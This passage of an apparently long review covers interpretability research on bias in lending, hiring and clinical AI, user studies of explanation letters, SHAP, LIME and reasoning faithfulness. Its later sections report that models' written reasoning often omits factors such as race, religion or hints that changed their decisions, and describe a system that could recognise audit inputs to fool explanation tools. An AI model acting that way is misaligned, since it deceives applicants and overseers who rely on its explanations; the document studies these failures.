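Sparse autoencoders did not help identify the model's information about race. Tripathy and Buckmann searched dictionaries from four layers of Gemma-3 for features whose activity varied with race after accounting for credit score, income and the other facts on the form. None of the leading features had a meaning related to race, perhaps because the information was spread over many features or because dictionaries of about 16,000 features were too small to isolate it.

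### Experiments by analysts at a bank

Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried several interpretability methods on financial text. They are quantitative analysts at Barclays, though the paper gives their own views. To monitor for bias, they made up a few prejudiced sentences about loan applicants and noted which features in a Gemma model responded strongly. They then scored new text by

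bias ratio = active features related to bias / all active features

and had the software flag anything above a threshold. "Loan denied due to high default rates among female entrepreneurs" scored 0.36, and the software flagged it. "Application assessed based on income, and debt-to-income ratio" scored 0.25 and passed.

Five published examples are too few to estimate how often the monitor would be wrong. A quarter of the features active on an ordinary sentence were counted as related to bias, which suggests that many of those features respond to something else. The monitor also checks the wording of a file, not the reason for a decision. It might flag a loan officer's prejudiced note but miss a model that disadvantages women on forms with no prejudiced wording.

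In another experiment, they amplified a feature for credit risk while a Gemma model sorted statements about companies into five categories, from very positive to very negative. The number of "very positive" statements it classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. This may be an easy way to adapt a model to a lender's purposes, but it doesn't show why the model chose any of its original labels.

Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that finding an important neuron or attention head does not always clarify how something like a credit score influenced the final decision. They recommend combining mechanistic interpretability with methods that treat the model as a black box. They also note that financial firms have not widely adopted mechanistic techniques.

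### Bias that appears in realistic hiring prompts

A model that treats people equally when given a six-line form may not do so when given more information about them. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found this in hiring, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for signals of race and gender, and always told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models they tested.

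Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details to the prompts, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the prompts and models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, these details produced gaps of up to 12 points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that references to diversity in Meta's careers page were causing the bias, but it remained about as large when they removed them.

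The gaps were hard to predict. With Meta's description in the prompt, the three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So if our lender tested its model for bias and then added a paragraph about its lending policy to the prompt, it would no longer know whether the test result held.

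The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reached a different decision on 63 CVs when only the signal of race or gender changed, without any mention of that signal in its reasoning. An employer that copied those reasons into a rejection letter would have left out a deciding factor.

### Removing the bias by editing activations

Karvonen and Marks could reduce the gaps in the open models by changing their activations. They used a separate set of artificial texts with names typical of each group. For race and for gender, they averaged the activations over each group, took the difference between the two averages and rescaled it to get a direction. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

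new activation = activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If texts about Black candidates averaged 3 along the race direction and texts about White candidates averaged 1, the edit would set every text to 2. Later layers could then no longer use that direction to separate the groups, though they might still use others. The edit ran at every layer and every position in the text.

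It brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also slightly reduced general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest loss in Gemma-3 12B. A simpler method, setting the position along each direction to zero, had worked for two of the models but severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

Karvonen and Marks's experiment is better evidence of what a model uses than Tripathy and Buckmann's steering. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated an existing gap in interview rates by neutralizing information about race and gender, without amplifying anything to forty times its normal size.

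Karvonen and Marks's method also helps detect proxies for race. They replaced the names on some CVs with membership of a college alumni network. Some candidates had attended Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same cities but have mostly White students. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Comparing the CVs could not show that race was responsible, because a college also indicates prestige and location. But their edit to the models, which they had derived from names alone, removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it. A lender could test postcodes in the same way, with the same caveat about house prices.

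An employer could, in principle, apply this method to one rejected candidate by running the CV with and without the edit. A changed answer would suggest that information about race or gender had contributed to the decision. Karvonen and Marks measured averages and did not test this use. The edit also moved overall acceptance rates by up to 1.8 points in settings without bias, so some individual answers probably changed for unrelated reasons. Their hiring prompts were simpler than real ones, and most lacked detailed job descriptions. They compared only Black with White candidates and male with female candidates.

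### Race in clinical notes

Sparse autoencoders gave more mixed results in medicine. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, searched two Gemma-2 models for features that predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black or a White patient. They first had to replace some of the features' public labels, because one labelled as vehicle maintenance responded to heart valve replacements.

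In both models, the feature that best predicted race was active on phrases such as "African American" and on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. Someone testing the model with edited prompts would have had to think of these associations in advance, whereas they could be found in the dictionary.

Ahsan and Wallace then amplified the feature while asking whether each of 500 patients was likely to become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying features for White patients changed the share by only -1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. However, they chose the amplification strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the figures show how far the feature can push a model, not how much it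 affects an ordinary assessment.

Ablation worked well on a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and ablating the feature lowered it to 46%.

Ahsan and Wallace inserted a patient's race into real hospital records and asked the models about diagnoses. They did the same with written scenarios about pain medication. In all five combinations of task and model, changing the stated race significantly changed the margin between "yes" and "no". For uterine fibroids, the larger model's margin was 0.51 higher when the patient was Black, and setting all the features related to race to zero reduced that difference by only 0.05. Setting the features to zero had no effect in three of the five combinations. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better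 in four combinations but overcorrected in the fifth.

This result is a problem for anyone who plans to explain decisions by listing labelled features. Editing the note showed that race affected the model's margin, yet the features named after race accounted for only about a tenth of the effect on the fibroid question. Such an explanation would have left out the rest or listed it under other labels. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that longer notes mix race with clinical concepts, so removing one may remove the other. Karvonen and Marks may have had more success because they edited whole directions in every layer, but they also used different models and tasks.

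### Reports on chest X-rays

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 features and had GPT-4o label each one. They scored how well each label predicted its feature's activity, where 0.5 is about as good as guessing. Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5.

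Some of the good labels were clinically specific, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube. But Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text that accompanied the X-rays, because they did not trust it to read the images, so it may have missed features that respond to something visible. Steering with the better features had mixed success. A radiologist who asked why the model had reported an enlarged heart might well get a list of features that nobody can label reliably.

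Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, improved X-ray reports without relying on labels. They switched off hundreds of candidate features one at a time and counted the clinical errors in the reports. They marked a feature for suppression if switching it off reduced errors, and for amplification if switching it off increased them. Suppressing and amplifying the marked features raised a combined quality score by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% in three models. The features worth amplifying were similar across the models, but those worth suppressing were specific to each. A hospital could use this method to get better drafts and still be unable to explain why a draft mentions fluid around the lungs.

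### Explaining predictions for individual patients

The only study that set out to explain single cases concerns intensive care. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) used models that take 48 hours of measurements and predict whether a patient will die in hospital, return within 30 days or stay for more than a week. These models are specialized for numerical records, unlike general language models. They tested five types of model on tens of thousands of past hospital stays.

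Their version of a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns that recur across patients. Each pattern consists of one or more periods of time and a short list of variables. A second network, the selector, picks out the patterns that matter most for one patient's prediction. For example, an explanation might be that signs of shock between hours 20 and 30, seen in blood pressure and the dose of a supporting drug, raised the predicted risk of death. A doctor could check that against the chart, which is close to what American law requires for software to avoid regulation as a medical device.

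To test the explanations, Yeo and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked measurements with the same patient's nearest other reading and recorded how much the prediction changed. A larger change means the explanation had found measurements the model relied on. Their method did best on four of the five types of model, with an average change on one of them of 0.097, against 0.062 for the best alternative. On the fifth type it did much worse, at 0.016 against 0.071, apparently because that model mixes information from different variables too early for the dictionary to separate it.

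The explanations were also fairly stable. When Yeo and colleagues retrained the selector on the same dictionary, about 53 of its top 64 choices stayed the same. When they retrained everything, the variables in the resulting patterns overlapped by 77%. Both figures are much higher than the 4% median overlap between Mahale's circuits, though the two studies measured different things.

Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 pattern labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. They also compared written explanations based on these patterns with ones based on an older method that scores each measurement separately. A majority usually preferred the pattern-based explanations for clinical reasoning and practical use, but the two were nearly tied on faithfulness. Without the labels, the patterns no longer had a clear advantage. A language model with access to the patient's data wrote the explanations,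 and Yeo and colleagues warn that such a model can write fluent text from any source. The clinicians' preferences are therefore weak evidence that the explanations are true.

Removing the patterns in order of importance made the predictions steadily worse, so the patterns contributed to those predictions. The method lists the contributing patterns for each patient, which may be all a doctor needs. It doesn't trace how the model combined them, which an attribution graph is meant to do.

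These experiments used invented applications, altered CVs and existing hospital data. None ran in a system that was making decisions about real people. The table separates detection (finding a problem or a concept in a model), mitigation (changing the model's behaviour) and explanation of one person's result.

| Study | Detection | Mitigation | Explanation of a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
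| Tripathy and Buckmann, lending | Equal approval rates, but internal information about names that can change decisions when amplified | Not attempted | No; swapping the names, not steering, identified the 22 pairs in which the name mattered |
| Tatsat and Shater, finance | Biased wording in a few invented sentences | Steering improved sentiment labels, not loan decisions | No |
| Karvonen and Marks, hiring | Gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates | Gaps usually below 1 point after editing | No, though the edit could be tried on one CV |
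| Ahsan and Wallace, clinical notes | Links between race and stigmatizing terms | Good on invented patients, almost none on realistic tasks | No |
| Bouzid and colleagues, X-rays | Reliable labels for 1.8% of features | Mixed success | No |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, X-rays | Features that raise or lower error counts | Quality score up by 5.4% to 17.0% | No |
| Yeo and colleagues, intensive care | Clinical patterns that contribute to predictions | Not attempted | Partly; patterns, times and variables for each patient, but not the steps between them |

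## Can the people who receive the explanation understand and use it?

The clinicians in Yeo and colleagues' study usually preferred explanations based on clinical patterns, but people can like an explanation without being able to use it. The law requires intelligible explanations so that people can act on them, and a test of comprehension should check whether they can. An applicant has to spot a mistake and contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. A clinician has to decide whether to follow a recommendation for one patient. A supervisor has to use the explanation to make a prediction about the model, then test that prediction.

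Satisfaction and trust are easier to measure than comprehension, but they don't reliably follow it. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether a model had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know. Everyone saw three examples of the digit the model had chosen. One group saw the examples most similar to the image, and the other saw examples more typical of that digit. The second group judged 70% of the model's answers correctly, compared with 65% in the first, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the system or their satisfaction, so a survey of opinions would have missed the improvement.

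### When more explanation made people worse at objecting

In a much larger experiment on credit, confidence and performance moved in opposite directions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults for *Credit where credit is due*, a research note that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published without adopting its views. Each person reviewed five invented credit-card applications and either accepted or challenged the lender's decision on each. The researchers paid participants for right answers and warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors.

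Two of the decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it used only debt collection accounts and left out favourable facts such as an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of letter. The control letter listed all the data the lender held, with averages for past applicants and the source of each item. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third added averages and sources to that list, and the fourth also gave the exact rule. The table shows the control group's results and the other groups' differences from them in percentage points.

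| Participants who | All data held | Factors used | Factors used, averages and sources | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | -6 | -6 | -18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | -11 | -15 | -20 |
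| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who saw the factors were better at saying which one mattered most, so in the ordinary sense they understood the algorithm better. But they were worse at noticing that it had made a bad decision. In the case that relied on one factor, 41% of those who saw the exact rule accepted the wrongful refusal, compared with 23% of the control group.

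Belton and colleagues suggest that readers who know the rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is sensible. They did not design the experiment to test this, and the control letter may have had another advantage. That letter, reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), warned that the algorithm did not always consider all the information listed. The warning was a useful hint in the case of the ignored income, and the other letters didn't include it. However, it can't explain the effect of including the rule, because the third and fourth letters were otherwise identical, and adding the rule lowered the share of people who challenged the one-factor refusal from 71% to 59%.

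The participants judged invented applications. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the letters was better than no explanation. The researchers also used a simplified model of missed payments to help decide which refusals were wrong, and a real lender might have defended some of those refusals. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who wants to send applicants an account of a model's mechanism. Like the exact rule, such an account describes how the model reached its decision, and an applicant might accept the refusal because the explanation is coherent.

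People also misread simpler explanations, as in two studies that Lincroft and colleagues cite. In one, by Schuff and colleagues, readers assumed that highlighted text had caused the model's output, even where the model had not relied on it. In the other, by Kaur and colleagues, machine-learning practitioners trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and used it in ways the methods could not support. Technical training may therefore not be enough to keep a bank's validators from making the same mistake.

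Teaching people how a model works has had mixed results. Lincroft and colleagues cite work by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and its limitations made people ignore more of its correct recommendations without making them less likely to accept wrong ones. In a study by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's responses.

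### Beginners with mechanistic tools

There is little direct evidence on how non-experts understand mechanistic explanations. Lincroft and colleagues' PatchLens is a website where people can use the logit lens and activation patching on large models by clicking and dragging. The researchers randomly assigned 61 people without a background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches how the parts of a language model fit together. The participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions.

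PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 questions in Transformer Explainer's favour to 0.34 in PatchLens's, so the result is inconclusive. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. PatchLens users found their tool less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. They also experimented more, with 21 of the 32 writing at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users.

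This test measured learning about language models in general, with questions such as whether a model produces text one token at a time. Nobody had to explain a decision. In the item closest to an applicant's question, people rated their own ability to explain why a model gave one response rather than another. PatchLens users' ratings rose somewhat more, but the comparison between the groups was again inconclusive. Self-ratings were also a poor guide to the difference in scores, since the two groups rated their understanding of the topics about equally, but PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and the others 67%.

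Before building the website, Lincroft and colleagues ran the workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, who used the logit lens. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour in a model. But they struggled to design experiments that would show whether the behaviour was general, and the student who found "steward" in the intermediate layers did not know how to draw firm conclusions from it. This would be a problem for a regulatory supervisor, who needs general claims.

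Some students declined to give an opinion of the technique. Others said their trust in it came from talking to the workshop's facilitators, not from the results. An applicant or a judge could likewise rely on the expert who presents an attribution graph rather than on the graph. Negative results are particularly hard for beginners to interpret. If a patch leaves the output unchanged, a researcher learns something about where the information isn't, but a beginner may not be able to rule out a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

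### Measuring an explanation by the decisions it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to measure usefulness directly. In their framework, the practical value of an explanation is

value = average quality of decisions with the explanation − average quality without it

where someone must first specify the decision, the possible actions and how good each outcome is. The value can be negative, as it was for the FCA letters that included the rule, if one takes the control letter as the baseline.

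They also prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who already has the inputs and the output and knows exactly how they relate to the right answer. An explanation can therefore help only because real people fall short of this ideal. Applicants fall far short of it, since they have never seen the lender's other cases, so explanations could still help them. But researchers must measure that benefit in people and cannot infer it from how much information the explanation contains.

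Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting ten random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than 2 points. People could already do that task well, so explanations could add little. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions that people made with the help of AI.

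One of their demonstrations used sparse autoencoders. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A judge saw an input, one model's output, and descriptions of one to five of the most important features, then had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. One or two features made no difference to accuracy. Three raised it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. The researchers estimated that three features already contained nearly all the useful information, so the judge left much of it unused.

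However, the judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for people. The same model had written the feature descriptions, so they may have suited it better than they would a human reader. Only the prompt with features included a line telling Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst, so part of the gain may have come from that line. The line can't explain why five features worked better than one, because it was the same in both cases. The result is weak evidence that the descriptions contain something usable, but it doesn't show whether a compliance officer could use them.

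Their medical example doesn't show whether clinicians can understand and use an explanation either. It concerns whether to order a biopsy, but software derived the doctors' decisions by applying a fixed rule to past radiology reports, so no doctor made a decision after seeing an explanation.

### From a graph to two reasons

Even a good graph has to be simplified to a few sentences before an applicant can use it, and each step removes information. An American notice could reduce the mortgage graph to "credit score" and "loan-to-value ratio". These two reasons account for 2.4 of the 4.2 points of total influence, or 57%. The notice would leave out stable income, the other features and the part that the graph couldn't explain.

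Most of this is harmless in a list of principal reasons, which doesn't have to mention what counted in the applicant's favour. But the list also omits how much either figure would have to change and whether changing one would be enough. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe a similar problem when engineers give managers a ranked list of influential variables. The engineers think the list explains the model, while the managers want to know how a feasible change would alter the prediction. This is a review's argument, not an experimental result, but an applicant would probably read a ranked list as the managers do. The lender can get the answer from an edited form and should put it in the letter.

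A short list of reasons also hides what the model left out. In the FCA experiment, letters that listed only the factors used made it harder to notice that the algorithm had failed to use an income of £280,000. An attribution graph has the same weakness because it shows only active features. A lender could reduce the problem by sending applicants all the data it held about them and marking which items affected the result.

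Simplification can also add claims. Suppose the lender asks a language model to turn the graph into a sentence, and it writes, "We refused the loan because your limited equity and weak credit history make default more likely." An underwriter would accept this immediately because it is what an underwriter would say. The ablation experiments support part of it, since they showed that both sets of features counted against the applicant.

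The graph has no group of features for default, and none of the experiments tested whether the model represents it. "Make default more likely" is also a claim about borrowers in general, which the lender would need repayment records to support. "Weak credit history" goes beyond the evidence too, because the form contains a score of 640 but no history. The sentence is easier to understand than the graph partly because it gives a reason for the decision that nobody found in the network.

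The applicant can't detect any of this from the letter, and a better-written summary would make it harder to detect. The analyst should therefore check the summary phrase by phrase, matching each claim to an experiment that could have shown it to be false. Here, she would cut the sentence down to the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The lender could explain why it cares about those figures in a separate sentence about its lending policy.

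### A study that would settle the matter

A study of mortgage applicants would need refusals with known faults. Researchers could take a working model and plant some, for instance by entering a wrong income on certain forms or by training one version of the model to ignore income altogether. They would mix these cases with sound refusals and randomly assign people to one of four letters:

1. the decision and all the data the lender held;
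2. the same, plus the principal reasons and a change that would have led to approval, both found by editing the form;
3. the second letter, plus a plain summary of the mechanistic evidence;
4. the second letter, plus a summary of the same length and style taken from a different application.

The fourth letter is a placebo. The random highlights in the hotel experiment show that one is necessary. If the placebo works as well as the third letter, the third letter's benefit comes from giving people more to read or from sounding technical, not from the mechanism.

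The main outcome would be whether people challenge the faulty refusals on the right grounds and leave the sound ones alone. The researchers would also ask each person what they would change before applying again, then make that change on the form and rerun the model to see whether the change leads to approval. They would record confidence and satisfaction separately and not count either as comprehension.

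Going by the FCA annex's calculation, each group would need 2,215 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points from a baseline of 50%, with a correction for three comparisons. Four groups would again require 8,860. Recruiting that many people who have recently been refused a mortgage would be difficult, but detecting a difference of 10 points would take only about a quarter as many. If the third letter did better than both the second and the fourth, lenders would have a reason to tell applicants about the mechanism. If it didn't, lenders could still use the mechanistic evidence to check the letter, but should leave it out of the text.

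In tests with clinicians, the researchers should report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, because an average can hide over-reliance. Suppose a model advises on 100 patients, choosing between two options for each, and is right about 80 of them. Without an explanation, doctors follow 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 70 + 12 = 82 good decisions. With an explanation, they follow 76 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so they make 76 + 8 = 84. They make more good decisions overall, but they now accept 60% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm patients suffer when doctors follow wrong advice and when they reject correct advice, so the researchers would have to agree with clinicians on how to weigh these mistakes before seeing the results.

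## Do other ways of explaining a decision meet the duty better?

In the proposed trial, mechanistic evidence has to improve on a letter that the lender could write just by editing the form. Lenders can also estimate how much each input variable mattered, replace the network with a model simple enough to read, or pass on the network's own written reasons for its decision. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR treats an explanation more favorably because the lender looked inside the network.

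### Editing the form

The lender changes a fact, reruns the model and records the new margin. Suppose it gets these results for our applicant:

| Credit score | Loan-to-value ratio | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 92% | -1.2 | Deny |
| 720 | 92% | +2.0 | Approve |
| 640 | 85% | +0.3 | Approve |
| 660 | 90% | +0.4 | Approve |

The last three rows are all true input counterfactuals, so the lender has to choose which to report. An applicant with savings would want to know about the 85% ratio, while one without savings would rather hear about the score. A search that pairs every score from 640 to 850 in steps of 10 with every whole-number ratio from 70% to 92% takes only 506 runs, whereas one attribution graph takes an analyst hours.

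These statements are also causal without needing a feature dictionary, a label or a replacement model. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) cites the argument that counterfactuals suit human reasoning because they contrast what happened with what might have happened.

The main difficulty is making realistic edits. If the lender changes the ratio to 85% but not the loan amount or the property's value, the form contradicts itself. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test for loans, hiring and university admissions. Language models proposed facts that might matter, wrote paired versions of each application and checked whether the edits had changed anything else. The check removed 42% of the proposed facts. Some unlikely combinations still passed the check, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

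A lender that asks the model what would have changed its answer, instead of searching for it, may get a poor explanation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this on seven models with simple tasks, such as predicting from four facts whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. They ran each model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. When asked for a change that would reverse a prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to describe a house above the threshold, it chose the largest one available, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. When asked for the *smallest* change, the models often gave one that didn't work. On a task about personal income, the average share of changes that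 worked fell from 97% to 36%.

Our applicant might therefore be told that a score of 850 and a ratio of 50% would have been enough, which is true but useless, or that a score of 645 would have been, which is false. Newer models may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this test. The lender would have to rerun the model to check the answer, so it may as well do the search itself.

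### Dividing the refusal among the inputs

SHAP uses the *Shapley value* from game theory, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input variables, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's margin and a reference applicant's. The software switches the variables one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages each variable's effect across the orders.

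Suppose the reference is a typical approved applicant with a score of 720, a ratio of 80% and a margin of +3.0. Changing only the score to 640 lowers the margin to +0.8, and changing only the ratio to 92% lowers it to +2.0. Our applicant's margin is -1.2, so the two variables together must account for a difference of -4.2.

| Order of changes | Effect of credit score | Effect of loan-to-value ratio |
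|---|---|---|
| Score first | 0.8 − 3.0 = -2.2 | -1.2 − 0.8 = -2.0 |
| Ratio first | -1.2 − 2.0 = -3.2 | 2.0 − 3.0 = -1.0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **-2.7** | **-1.5** |

The shares add up to exactly -4.2, and the credit score comes first. With ten variables there are more than 3.6 million orders, so the software samples only some of them.

The result depends on the reference applicant, or *baseline*. Suppose the lender instead uses the average of all its applicants, with a score of 660, a ratio of 80% and a margin of +1.4. Lowering the score to 640 now reduces the margin by 0.6 at a ratio of 80% and by 0.7 at 92%, so the score's share is -0.65. The ratio's share is -1.95, so it now ranks first, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. This doesn't disqualify SHAP, since Regulation B's commentary also lets creditors choose a comparison group, but the lender should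 choose the baseline before it sees the result.

Correlated variables cause two further problems. The software may switch variables in a way that combines our applicant's 92% ratio with another borrower's loan amount and property value, and the model's response to that impossible form may mean little. Variables that carry similar information can also split a contribution between them. If the form listed missed payments as well as the credit score, the score's -2.7 might become -1.35 for each, and the ratio, at -1.5, would become the leading reason.

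LIME, the other popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most, and reports each input's weight as its importance. The alterations are random, so a second run can give different weights.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied SHAP and LIME to a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important variables, but with only 17 variables to choose from, two random lists of ten would share about six. They agreed much less about the order, which matters for a list of principal reasons.

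Pratama and Tseng also report that income's contribution was positive for about half of applicants and negative for the rest, which they treat as instability. That seems too harsh, because SHAP compares each applicant with a reference group, so a high income should count in the applicant's favour and a low one against. Their other finding is harder to dismiss. In one case, they asked a small language model to describe the effects of the four leading factors, and it reversed the direction of three. A larger model might make fewer such mistakes.

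Both methods use artificial applications. A dishonest lender could build a system that recognizes these and judges them by credit score alone, while judging real applications by ethnicity. Both methods would then attribute the system's decisions to credit score. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites this kind of manipulation in its case for mechanistic evidence. The same trick would work on edited forms only if the system could tell them from real applications.

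Even so, SHAP produces a ranked list of factors for every applicant, which is very close to what an American notice contains. An input counterfactual doesn't rank the reasons. The lender could draft the list with SHAP and check it with edited forms.

### Using a model that people can read

Pratama and Tseng cite a more radical answer from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In 2019 she argued that the failures of after-the-fact explanations are a reason to make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable from the start, so that the calculation itself serves as the explanation.

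The conventional scorecard from earlier gave our applicant 105 points in total. If the pass mark is 145, anyone can see that the application fell 40 points short and where it lost them. An *additive model* is more flexible:

total = f(credit score) + g(income) + h(loan-to-value ratio)

where f, g and h can be curves, which the lender can plot and inspect. The price of this simplicity is that each variable has the same effect whatever the others are. In the SHAP example, the low score cost 2.2 at one ratio and 3.2 at another. An additive model would miss this unless its designers added a term for the pair.

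How much accuracy a lender gives up is less clear. Summarizing earlier benchmarks, Pratama and Tseng describe the advantage of tree-based models over logistic regression, a standard readable method, as "material but not overwhelming". In the same benchmarks, tree-based models beat neural networks on typical credit data. So on accuracy alone, a language model is a strange choice for a mortgage form that contains only a few numbers.

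Their results also show that a better accuracy score can make little practical difference. Their elaborate combination of five models ranked borrowers significantly better than the strongest single model. But at the cut-off they chose, it missed only six fewer defaults out of 1,422 than a well-tuned random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), which reduced estimated costs by less than 2%. A random forest isn't readable either, so this comparison doesn't show how much a lender would lose by using a scorecard.

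Scorecards are harder to use with text and images because they need facts arranged in columns, which an applicant's letter about a gap in employment doesn't provide. A language model could extract the facts and leave the decision to the scorecard. The lender could then show the applicant the extracted facts to correct, but any information without a column would be lost. With a chest X-ray, even this approach may fail, because individual pixels mean nothing to a doctor and nobody may know which measurements to extract.

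Changing models also helps only future applicants. A scorecard can't explain why a language model refused someone last month.

### The reasons the model writes

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model cannot reach its decision without those steps, the text is part of what causes the decision, which makes it better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. But as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, even this reasoning may leave out some of what the model used.

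In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often 12 open-weight reasoning models fail to acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases by the main measure and 82.6% by a second measure. On the main measure, models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

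A rough keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that kept only the final answer would therefore lose most of what the reasoning had disclosed. These figures aren't error rates for lending, because an explicit hint in an exam question is very different from a detail on a mortgage form.

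Arcuschin and colleagues' test on loans is closer. They gave seven models 2,500 invented applications and looked for facts that changed approval rates but that the models' reasoning cited in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical ones, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and as outweighed by other strengths for the other, though either explanation would have seemed reasonable by itself.

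*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason were significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that had influenced their answers. But Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart on loan decisions and found no such improvement. The lender also can't judge the reasoning by the quality of the decision, because *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. By its measure, the reasoning did represent the final answer less faithfully when the model was more uncertain, so explanations may be less reliable for borderline applicants.

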